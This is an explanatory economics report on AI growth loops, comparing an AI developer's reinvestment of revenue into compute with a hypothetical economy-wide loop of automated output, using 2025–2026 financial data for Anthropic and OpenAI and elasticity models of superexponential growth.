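# Two reinvestment loops in AI growth: a developer's revenue and an economy's automated output

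## What are the two loops, and what does superexponential growth mean?

A business or a country can grow by using part of what it produces this year to produce more next year. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this reinvestment loop two new forms. The first is already under way. A company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, spends its revenue on compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models), builds better models and sells more. The second is still hypothetical and would begin if machines could do essentially all the work of producing goods and services, including making more machines, so that an economy could turn its output into additional workers. Researchers disagree about how fast either loop could drive growth, and above all about whether that growth would keep speeding up.

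### The firm loop and the economy-wide loop

In the firm loop, a developer spends its revenue on compute, uses the compute to provide more and better AI services, and earns more revenue by selling those services to outside buyers. A bakery grows the same way when its owner spends the takings on a second oven, sells more bread, and then buys a third. This works for as long as the town wants more bread. The customers earn their wages elsewhere, and a new oven doesn't increase the amount of flour the miller can produce.

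In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes the company's growth as a "flywheel" with the same steps. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its revenue run rate (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Compute and revenue rose together, as we would expect from the loop, but investors also paid for some of the compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer, xAI, had raised roughly $94 billion between them by October 2025, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The flywheel also needs customers. Friar wrote in a later post, *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026),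 that OpenAI judges each investment partly "by the demand it can serve".

In the economy-wide loop, AI labour (work that AI systems and the machines they run do in place of people) and other machines produce output. The economy invests part of that output in more machines, compute and AI labour, which then produce more output. The loop resembles a farmer keeping back some of the harvest as seed. The farmer needs no customer to grow a bigger crop next year, only more land and workers, but the AI loop also supplies its own workers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes robots that work and earn money, which pays for more robots, and the larger group then earns more money still.

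The important difference between the loops is what each leaves out. The firm loop leaves out the buyers, the chip makers, the power companies and everyone who works for them. A developer that doubles its compute does not double its customers' incomes or the number of electricians who can wire a data centre. The economy-wide loop itself produces the chip factories, power stations and electricians. It mainly leaves out things that nobody can manufacture, such as land.

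### One equation for three kinds of growth

A single equation covers every kind of growth that the two loops might show:

dx/dt = a·x^φ

Here x is the size of whatever is growing (such as a developer's revenue or an economy's output), dx/dt is how much it grows per year, a is a constant that sets the pace, and φ (phi) describes how the yearly increase depends on size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(φ−1), and the sign of φ−1 determines how that rate changes as x grows.

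If φ is exactly one, the growth rate is the same at every size. This is exponential growth, like that of a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If φ is below one, the rate falls as x gets larger, so x still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If φ is above one, the rate rises as x gets larger, and this is superexponential growth. For example, when φ is 1.2, each doubling of x multiplies the amount added per year by about 2.3, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 per cent.

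Suppose that in each case the first doubling takes ten years. Later doublings then take this long:

| | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second doubling | 11.5 years | 10 years | 8.7 years |
| Third doubling | 13.2 years | 10 years | 7.6 years |
| Fifth doubling | 17.4 years | 10 years | 5.7 years |
| Tenth doubling | 34.8 years | 10 years | 2.9 years |
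| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 202 years | 100 years | 58 years |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the previous one. The first takes 10 years, the second 8.7, the third 7.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take about 77 years in total, at which point x becomes infinite in the equation. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it is called hyperbolic, and the equation produces it for every φ above one. Starting from size x₀, x reaches infinity after 1/(a·(φ−1)·x₀^(φ−1)) years.

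Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. If an outside force raises the growth rate by, say, 3 per cent of its current value each year, growth keeps speeding up, yet x is finite on every date. The exponent φ measures only the acceleration that comes from x's own size, which is the kind a reinvestment loop would have to produce.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to about 2,000 years of world population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose with tongue in cheek. Real population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He found an exponent of about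 1.55 and a median date for infinity of 2047. He does not expect infinite output, and he reads the result as a sign that the system is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. His own check also counts against simple extrapolation, since world growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the fitted model predicts. An exponent fitted to past growth may not hold even for the next decade, because the mechanism behind it can change.

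### What sets the exponent

Economists measure such mechanisms with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a shop spends 1 per cent more on advertising and sells 0.3 per cent more as a result, the elasticity of its sales with respect to advertising is 0.3. The exponent φ is also an elasticity, because when x rises by 1 per cent, the yearly addition to x rises by φ per cent.

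For a loop of several steps, φ is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Suppose, with invented numbers for the firm loop, that 1 per cent more compute lets a developer supply 1.1 per cent more AI services (counting quality as well as quantity), that 1 per cent more services brings in 0.8 per cent more revenue because prices must fall to attract buyers, and that 1 per cent more revenue pays for 1 per cent more new compute. After one pass through the loop, a 1 per cent rise in compute produces a further rise of 1.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.88 per cent, so φ is below one and growth slows. If revenue rose in full proportion to services, φ would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. One low elasticity can therefore offset high ones elsewhere in the loop, and in the firm loop the low one may well be the response of revenue to services.

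Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this method to study AI systems that help to improve AI. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and, where several loops feed the same quantity, add the results. A total below one means that growth fizzles out, a total above one means that growth sustains its own acceleration, and a total of exactly one is the boundary between the two. The same test applies to both loops because output in their model can stand for either a country's gross domestic product or a single AI firm's revenue. For the single firm, they assume that it can buy more chips without much effect on their price, which is a safer assumption for a small buyer than for a very large one. Elasticities can also change, so a loop may pass the test for a while and then fail it, producing a spurt of growth.

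### Why growth is steady today

Whether the economy as a whole passes the test depends on which of its inputs are accumulable, the economists' term for inputs that reinvestment can increase. Machines, buildings and chips are accumulable because a society can make more of them by consuming less of what it produces, but the human workforce is not, at least over a few decades. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, explains that capital grows along with output and labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input that holds output back.

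Capital earns roughly a third of income, which in the standard model means that 1 per cent more machines, with the same workers, yields about a third of a per cent more output. Doubling the number of machines in the country would then raise output by only about 26 per cent, since most of the new machines would have nobody to run them. The other link in the loop, from output to new machines, has an elasticity of about one if people save a constant share of their income. The exponent test multiplies these two elasticities, and the product is about one third, far below one, so growth from investment in machines alone would fade away.

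Growth has not faded, because technology has kept improving and, in most countries, the number of workers has risen. Better technology has made each worker in rich countries around 2 per cent more productive a year since the Industrial Revolution. The standard model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, takes the growth rates of technology and the workforce as given. Investment keeps the stock of machines growing in step with them, and the whole economy eventually grows at their combined rate.

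That explains why growth does not accelerate without limit. It explains less well why growth has been so steady. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, objects that Solow in effect built steadiness into the model by assuming a constant rate of technical progress. To show what happens without that assumption, Roodman starts an economy with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, the economy reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, machines and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so its inputs triple and output rises ninefold to 36. The example does not depend on AI, only on people and ideas, as well as machines, increasing when output does.

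For most of history, new ways to grow wheat or raise sheep fed larger populations, which had more ideas. Once families in richer countries began to have fewer children, extra output no longer brought extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in their review for Epoch AI, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, regard this as a good account of both the long acceleration and its end, because in the theory they favour, long-run growth depends on population growth. The fit is imperfect. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at much the same rate. Still, hardly anyone disputes that today's economy cannot turn output into workers, and AI labour would remove that limit.

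### The claim to be tested

Many people who compare the two loops conclude that only the economy-wide loop can plausibly become superexponential. That conclusion combines the claim that the firm loop cannot sustain acceleration with the claim that the economy-wide loop can, and either could be wrong without the other.

Growth can be fast without being superexponential. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled from 2023 to 2024 and rose a little more than threefold in 2025. Those three figures suggest roughly exponential growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive" for output growth of 30 per cent a year, so an economy that grew at exactly 30 per cent for ever would be explosive in their sense but not superexponential.

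The claim that the firm loop cannot accelerate rests on the developer's outside buyers and suppliers, who grow at their own pace and so should pull the product of elasticities below one as the developer gets larger. 80,000 Hours disagrees, arguing that a developer that doubles its revenue can buy more than twice the computing power, since chips keep improving, and that twice the computing power brings in more than twice the revenue, since the models get better as well as more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues think that firm-level loops may speed up AI capabilities with little effect on the wider economy. A short burst of acceleration would be compatible with the claim, but acceleration that lasted through many doublings would refute it.

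Automating labour is not enough to make the economy-wide loop accelerate. If the quality of machines stays the same, doubling both machines and AI labour produces about twice as much, which puts φ at one. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then becomes much faster but stays exponential, and turns superexponential only if the machines also get better at producing. The case for acceleration therefore depends on research, which has diminishing returns because each further improvement in a technology tends to take more effort than the last. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show that explosive growth requires the combined feedback from better technology and higher output to outweigh those diminishing returns.

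## How does a developer turn revenue into compute, and what limits it?

Until late 2026, outsiders could follow a developer's money only through run rates and leaks. On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must release before selling shares to the public, and a week later it added results up to the end of September. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the filing as the clearest view yet of how the companies building the most advanced models pay for them. We can use these accounts to trace the money through one turn of the firm loop.

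### One turn of the loop

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. Running Claude for paying customers cost $2.4 billion, or about $15 of every $100 of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of every $100, about $19 more went to marketing and the fees of cloud companies that resell Claude, and at least $36 went to compute for training new models, research and the company's own use of Claude. After salaries and other costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, or about $4 for every $100 of revenue.

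Anthropic has only recently had much revenue left to reinvest after paying to serve its customers. In the first half of 2025, serving them took $88 of every $100 of revenue. The company's total compute bill was then about twice its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so investors were paying for the research. Over the following year, revenue rose 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers rose only about 2.3-fold.

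Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and does not publish how it divides them between customers and research. The division affects current revenue because chips serving customers earn money immediately, while those training a new model earn nothing until the model goes on sale.

Developers then buy more compute, but they have to order it long before they can sell it, so they must guess at demand. A developer that orders too little must turn customers away or rent more at short notice. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Its total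 compute bill was $9.9 billion against revenue of $17 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70, and the company went back to an operating loss after its first profitable quarter.

A developer that orders too much compute pays for idle chips. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $900.9 billion by November, almost all for compute, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of the end of September.

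The loop completes a cycle when customers buy the new capacity, which so far they have done quickly. Anthropic wrote in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026.

### Money from outside the loop

OpenAI's sales covered slightly less than half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs outside money to keep spending at that pace. It had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which draws on press reports of an investor presentation.

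A developer can raise money for compute by selling shares. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of new shares in its initial public offering (IPO) in November, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists the seven as Google and Nvidia, which took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which took the rest. All of them make chips, supply parts for them or rent out computing power, so some of their money may come back to them as orders. This circular funding can pay for compute for a while without new customers. Shareholders set no date for repayment, but the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times a year's revenue at October's pace, which investors would pay only if they expected much larger sales later.

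Debt lets a developer build compute that its current revenue could not pay for, but the debt has to be repaid on schedule. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of spending on American data centres and equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme, most of which never went to Anthropic. For the chips, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal, which buys racks of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) as they become ready and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if the payments stop. Another $15.2 billion of debt paid for data centres at five sites under similar arrangements.

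Broadcom, which profits as more TPUs are deployed, promised the lenders that it would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part of that protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without protection. Google made similar promises for the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the next limit on the growth of compute. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which supports this conclusion. But Anthropic is a single developer that then grew faster than almost anyone expected, and lenders for most of the chip debt could rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

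A loan lets a developer buy compute sooner and pay for it out of later sales. Suppose a developer borrows $100 for chips at 5.75 per cent and repays it in equal instalments over five years. It then owes about $24 a year, whether or not customers are paying to use the chips. If sales grow as planned, the developer has gained a year or more on its rivals. If they don't, it has to repay the loan with money it would have spent on its next chips.

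The largest advance of all appears in other companies' accounts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres with their own money and rent them to developers, who pay as they use them or under long contracts. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and an investment professional, compiled the capital spending of these three firms together with Meta and Oracle in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), a working paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in June:

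| | Capital spending of the five firms | Relative to US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The figures are worldwide totals and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts. The 2027 figure is an estimate based on contracts and leases, because no company had given formal guidance.

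### What the spending has to earn

Wachter and Wachter take this spending as given and ask how productive AI must have become for the spending to break even. In their model, the AI sector keeps buying machines until one more dollar's worth earns only its annual cost. That cost is 25 per cent for wear, since chips and servers last about four years, plus a 15 per cent return for investors. Doubling AI's productivity doubles the stock of machines that firms want.

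The calibration starts from 2022. If the $155 billion spent that year only replaced a worn-out quarter of the stock, the stock was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five firms spend about $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount. Some of it replaces old machines and the rest enlarges the stock. Writing m for the size of the new stock relative to the old, the sum works out as

3.95 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75·m

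The first term replaces wear in the first year, the second enlarges the stock, and the third replaces wear on the larger stock over the following three years. The answer is m ≈ 2.7, so the spending breaks even only if AI-sector productivity has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

Under the same assumptions, a stock 2.7 times as large is worth about $1,670 billion and has to earn about 40 per cent of its value each year. That is about $670 billion, of which $420 billion replaces worn-out machines and $250 billion is profit for investors. In 2022 the required income was about $250 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales running at roughly $130 billion a year in autumn 2026. The same data centres also earn income from advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, but the gap gives a sense of how far spending has run ahead of developers' sales.

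The authors then consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50 per cent chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 per cent to express complete uncertainty. By 2030, AI adds about 5 per cent to output with no further jump, 20 per cent with one and 58 per cent with two.

How far to trust the 2.7 depends on the judgment of the firms that made the investments. Their managers may be caught up in a bubble, as managers were in the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre. Each firm may also be investing as if it would win a market that only one of them can win. The paper acknowledges both possibilities, and its separate calculations for each firm range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The model also holds the price of AI output constant however much is produced. If prices fall as supply grows, the same spending needs an even larger rise in productivity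 to break even.

### How far demand can carry the loop

The rate at which prices fall as supply grows limits the firm loop. The small model below, which is original to this report and uses invented numbers, makes this relationship exact.

Suppose that AI models stay as capable as they are now, so that twice the compute supplies twice the amount of the same service. Let K be a developer's compute and ε (epsilon) the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. To sell 1 per cent more, the developer has to cut its price by 1/ε per cent, so its revenue rises by only 1 − 1/ε per cent. In symbols,

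revenue = B·K^(1−1/ε)

where B is the size of outside demand, which grows as buyers become richer or more numerous. If ε is 2, revenue is B times the square root of K, and a developer needs four times the compute to double its revenue. If ε is 1 or less, selling more brings in no extra money and the loop stops at once.

Now let the developer spend a fixed share s of its revenue on chips that cost p per unit. Leaving wear aside, its compute grows each year by

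growth rate of K = s·B·K^(−1/ε) / p

As K gets larger, K^(−1/ε) gets smaller, and growth slows. Two things push the other way, the growth of B and the fall in p. The growth rate settles when the three effects cancel, which happens when

growth of K = ε × (growth of B + yearly fall in chip prices)

Take ε = 2, and suppose that outside demand B grows by 5 per cent a year while chips get 20 per cent cheaper. Compute then settles at growth of 2 × (5 + 20) = 50 per cent a year. Revenue grows by 5 per cent from B and by half of 50 per cent from compute, 30 per cent in all. Spending on chips also grows by 30 per cent, since the developer buys 50 per cent more of something that costs 20 per cent less. (These rates compound continuously, so 50 per cent a year multiplies compute by about 1.65 in twelve months.)

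A developer that starts far above this pace falls towards it. If its compute is growing at 200 per cent a year at the outset, the following years look like this:

| | Compute multiplies by | Revenue multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Year 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Year 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Year 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Year 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Eventually | 1.65 | 1.35 |

The final growth rate does not depend on the share s. A developer that reinvests twice as much of its revenue grows faster for some years and ends up with four times the compute, but then grows at the same 50 per cent. Outside finance has the same effect, because it lets a developer spend more than its revenue would allow. Even unlimited credit would not change the final rate. A developer that could borrow freely would buy chips until one more earned less than it cost, which is the point at which 80,000 Hours expects the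 loop to fizzle out. With ε = 2, an extra unit of compute earns B/(2√K) a year, so if it costs c a year, the developer stops at K = (B/2c)². This K also grows at twice the sum of the growth rate of B and the rate at which the cost of compute falls.

The loop therefore settles into steady growth at a rate set by changes in outside demand and chip prices. If outside demand and chip prices stood still, growth would fade to zero. The exponent φ from the first section is 1 − 1/ε here, which is below one for any finite ε.

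Two of the assumptions behind this result are doubtful. A single developer can grow faster than its market by taking customers from rivals, so its own ε is higher than the industry's, at least until it has won most of their customers. Capability also does not stay fixed, since the loop could itself raise B by producing better models. Demand for AI as a substitute for existing human work still has a ceiling, because buyers would pay no more for it than the people now doing the work earn. In the United States, that is roughly $21 trillion a year if wages are two thirds of the $31.5 trillion in output that Wachter and Wachter project for 2026.

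### Revenue since 2024

Sales have been growing far faster than any steady rate in the example. The run rates that the two companies or their backers have made public are:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | | about $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | over $25 billion | |
| April 2026 | | over $30 billion |
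| May 2026 | | over $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | |

None of these figures is audited. Anthropic announced its run rates for the end of 2025, April 2026 and May 2026, which Willison (2026) collects in a blog post. Its two earliest figures come from *Meet the father of Claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital, and its two latest come from the prospectus, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief gave its figures for 2024 and 2025, the February figure comes from Epoch AI, and OpenAI told investors in September that it had reached about $50 billion.

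Reports of OpenAI's revenue that autumn conflict, but the lower figure of about $50 billion a year looks safer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 29 September, cited unnamed sources who put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. That is hard to reconcile with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, an average pace of $40 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, with the quarter running nearly 20 per cent below the company's projections.

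The two columns also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). So Anthropic's lead is somewhat smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its run rate rose by roughly 40 to 50 per cent a month from the end of 2025 to May 2026, and by about 10 per cent a month from May to October. Quarterly revenue, a firmer measure, grew by more than 140 per cent in the second quarter and by about 47 per cent in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The demand model predicts this kind of slowing, but a shortage of chips would have much the same effect on revenue.

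For Anthropic, the shortage is probably the better explanation. A developer short of customers would have no reason to rent $5 billion of extra capacity at a premium. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute also rose about fivefold from early 2025 to mid-2026. With fixed demand, it should have fallen as compute grew, so B must have been growing very fast, partly because the models were getting better.

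There are still signs of limits on what buyers will spend. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and a start-up founder called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Both developers have cut what customers pay. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, lowered the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through both a lower price and greater efficiency.

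OpenAI looks closer to the demand limit. It cut prices aggressively in 2026, and only about 8.5 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users pay. If its run rate really was flat from September to November, lower prices had stopped increasing revenue, at least for the moment. Two months is too short to tell a limit from a pause, and a rival's better product would also flatten revenue.

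## Can the firm loop accelerate on its own?

Growth slows in the demand model partly because the model holds AI capability fixed. If better AI raises demand enough, revenue grows faster than compute and the loop speeds up.

### Does twice the compute earn more than twice the revenue?

Benjamin Todd argues in his article for 80,000 Hours that the firm loop does accelerate on its own. A developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its models, which should earn almost twice as much. It can also train new models with twice the compute, and each copy of the new models should be worth more. By Todd's figures, the leading developers' compute had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue about four- to fivefold. At the middle of both ranges, each 1 per cent of extra compute went with about 1.2 per cent of extra revenue.

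Todd also argues that doubled revenue buys more than double the compute. He cites a study of the chip industry, where research effort rose 18-fold after 1971 while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold. From the study's estimates, he calculates that doubling investment multiplied computing power by about five. That gain came from decades of research by a whole industry, and a single developer that places a larger order this year gains much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, and every buyer gets that improvement, however much it spends.

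Large orders can raise the price of computing power. The cost of renting a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks orders from OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. At the higher price, a developer that doubles its spending can rent only about 1.5 times as many chips. Developers that ordered earlier got more for their money. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple.

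The link from compute to revenue is easier to check, though the newer figures disagree:

| | Compute multiplied by | Revenue multiplied by | Extra revenue per 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers, per year (Todd) | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | about 1.2% |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 17 | 10 | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 4 | 14.7 | 1.9% |
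| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.7% |

The last column is the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates. The OpenAI row uses Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, while the Anthropic rows use spending on compute. None of the ratios is a true elasticity, because demand and technology were also changing.

Anthropic's year to mid-2026 fits Todd's argument best. Hindustan Times reports that its second-quarter revenue rose by 1,368 per cent over the year while its compute costs rose by 300 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports that customers' share of the compute bill fell from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later, so the company did not achieve this by moving compute from research to customers. Each dollar of compute spent on serving customers therefore brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier. Better models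 and the shortage of compute probably both contributed.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute costs grew faster than its revenue. Some of the increase went on higher prices for short-term capacity rather than more capacity, so the 0.7 in the table is too low. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth. Pedro Santa Cruz, a broker quoted in Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026), suggests watching whether compute's share of revenue falls once cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If it doesn't, falling prices are offsetting the savings. By contrast, OpenAI's revenue rose by roughly 50 per cent that quarter while its operating loss went only from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI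 Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, so its costs rose by only about a quarter.

Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes that effect by adding the two developers' revenue together. Combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a pace of 7.5-fold a year from January to August 2026. This superexponential growth, over more than five doublings, is the best evidence that the firm loop can accelerate. Growth had slowed by the end of October, when the two run rates totalled about $131 billion. That was roughly 25 per cent more than three months earlier, a pace of about 2.4-fold a year.

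### Training once and running many copies

Todd's argument relies on the fact that a company has to train every new engineer but can train an AI model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. It can therefore spend far more on training one model than anyone would spend on training one person. In 2025 Epoch AI worked out how strongly output should rise as a result.

Let T be the compute that trains a model and I the compute that runs it. Twice as many copies do twice the work, so output is proportional to I. Developers can also trade one sort of compute for the other. They can use a large model's answers to train a small one that is cheaper to run, which takes more training compute and less running compute. Or they can have a model write several answers and pick the best, which takes more running compute but gets better results from the same training. Suppose that ten times the training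 compute allows a developer to get the same output with 10^c times less running compute. Then

output is proportional to I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier research puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c is 1. Epoch AI's worked example compares four models, with compute in units of 10²⁶ calculations:

| | Training compute | Running compute | Total | Output |
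|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is Model A with twice as many copies. Model C has the same total compute as Model B but uses the extra for training, and it produces as much as Model B. Model D has both the extra copies and the extra training, so it uses twice the compute of Model A and does four times the work.

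A developer can trade compute for training against compute for running a model only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that returns can still increase as long as the ratio of T to I stays within that span, as it does when a developer always splits its compute in the same proportions. But output per chip can rise for only a limited number of doublings, because beyond some amount of training a model stops getting better at a given task, and writing even one word takes some minimum amount of calculation.

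Epoch AI also assumes stable prices, which is the assumption most likely to fail when a developer has to sell what its models produce. The demand model from the previous section can fill this gap, again as an illustration. If a developer splits its compute K in fixed proportions, its output is proportional to K^(1+c), and its revenue becomes

revenue = B·K^((1+c)(1−1/ε))

The exponent is above one only if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1 + 1/c. For each 1 per cent fall in price, buyers must increase their purchases by more than 2 per cent if c = 1, and by more than 3 per cent if c = 0.5. If c is 1 and ε is 2.5, the exponent is 1.2, which happens to match the middle of Todd's figures.

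### Adding research and data

Better models also help to find better algorithms, and revenue pays for data and experiments as well as training. Cunningham and colleagues combine all these links in one condition. As before, output can mean either GDP or one firm's revenue, and they regard the firm-level loop as "self-evidently already occurring". The condition uses eight elasticities, written here in simpler letters:

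| | A 1 per cent rise in | raises, by this many per cent, |
|---|---|---|
| m | AI capability | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| n | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| q | algorithmic efficiency | the pace of further algorithmic improvement |
| y | AI capability | revenue (or GDP) |
| t | training compute | AI capability |
| d | data | AI capability |
| e | compute for experiments | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
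| r | compute for running AI researchers | the pace of algorithmic improvement |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model of given ability. If it doubles, half the compute is enough. Growth sustains its own acceleration when

m·n/(1−q) + y·(t + d) + y·n·(e + r)/(1−q) > 1

The expression m·n/(1−q) describes AI improving AI without extra money, as better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. Dividing by 1−q accounts for research getting harder. A lasting 1 per cent increase in the pace of research eventually raises efficiency by 1/(1−q) per cent, which is half a per cent if q is −1 and 2 per cent if q is 0.5.

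The other two expressions involve money. In y·(t + d), better models earn more revenue, which buys training compute and data for even better models. In y·n·(e + r)/(1−q), the revenue pays for experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms. A developer could therefore accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to research, as long as y·(t + d) alone were above one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the research expression. They put the gain in research productivity at roughly 9 per cent per unit of capability, while acceleration from research alone would need 15 per cent, so m·n/(1−q) is about 0.6. The two expressions that include revenue would then have to add up to 0.4 for the loop to accelerate. If all of that came through training compute, doubling the compute would have to produce models good enough to raise revenue by about a third. That seems achievable for a developer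 whose revenue has recently risen much faster than its compute. The condition also leaves out revenue from running more copies for more customers, so it may understate the strength of the firm loop.

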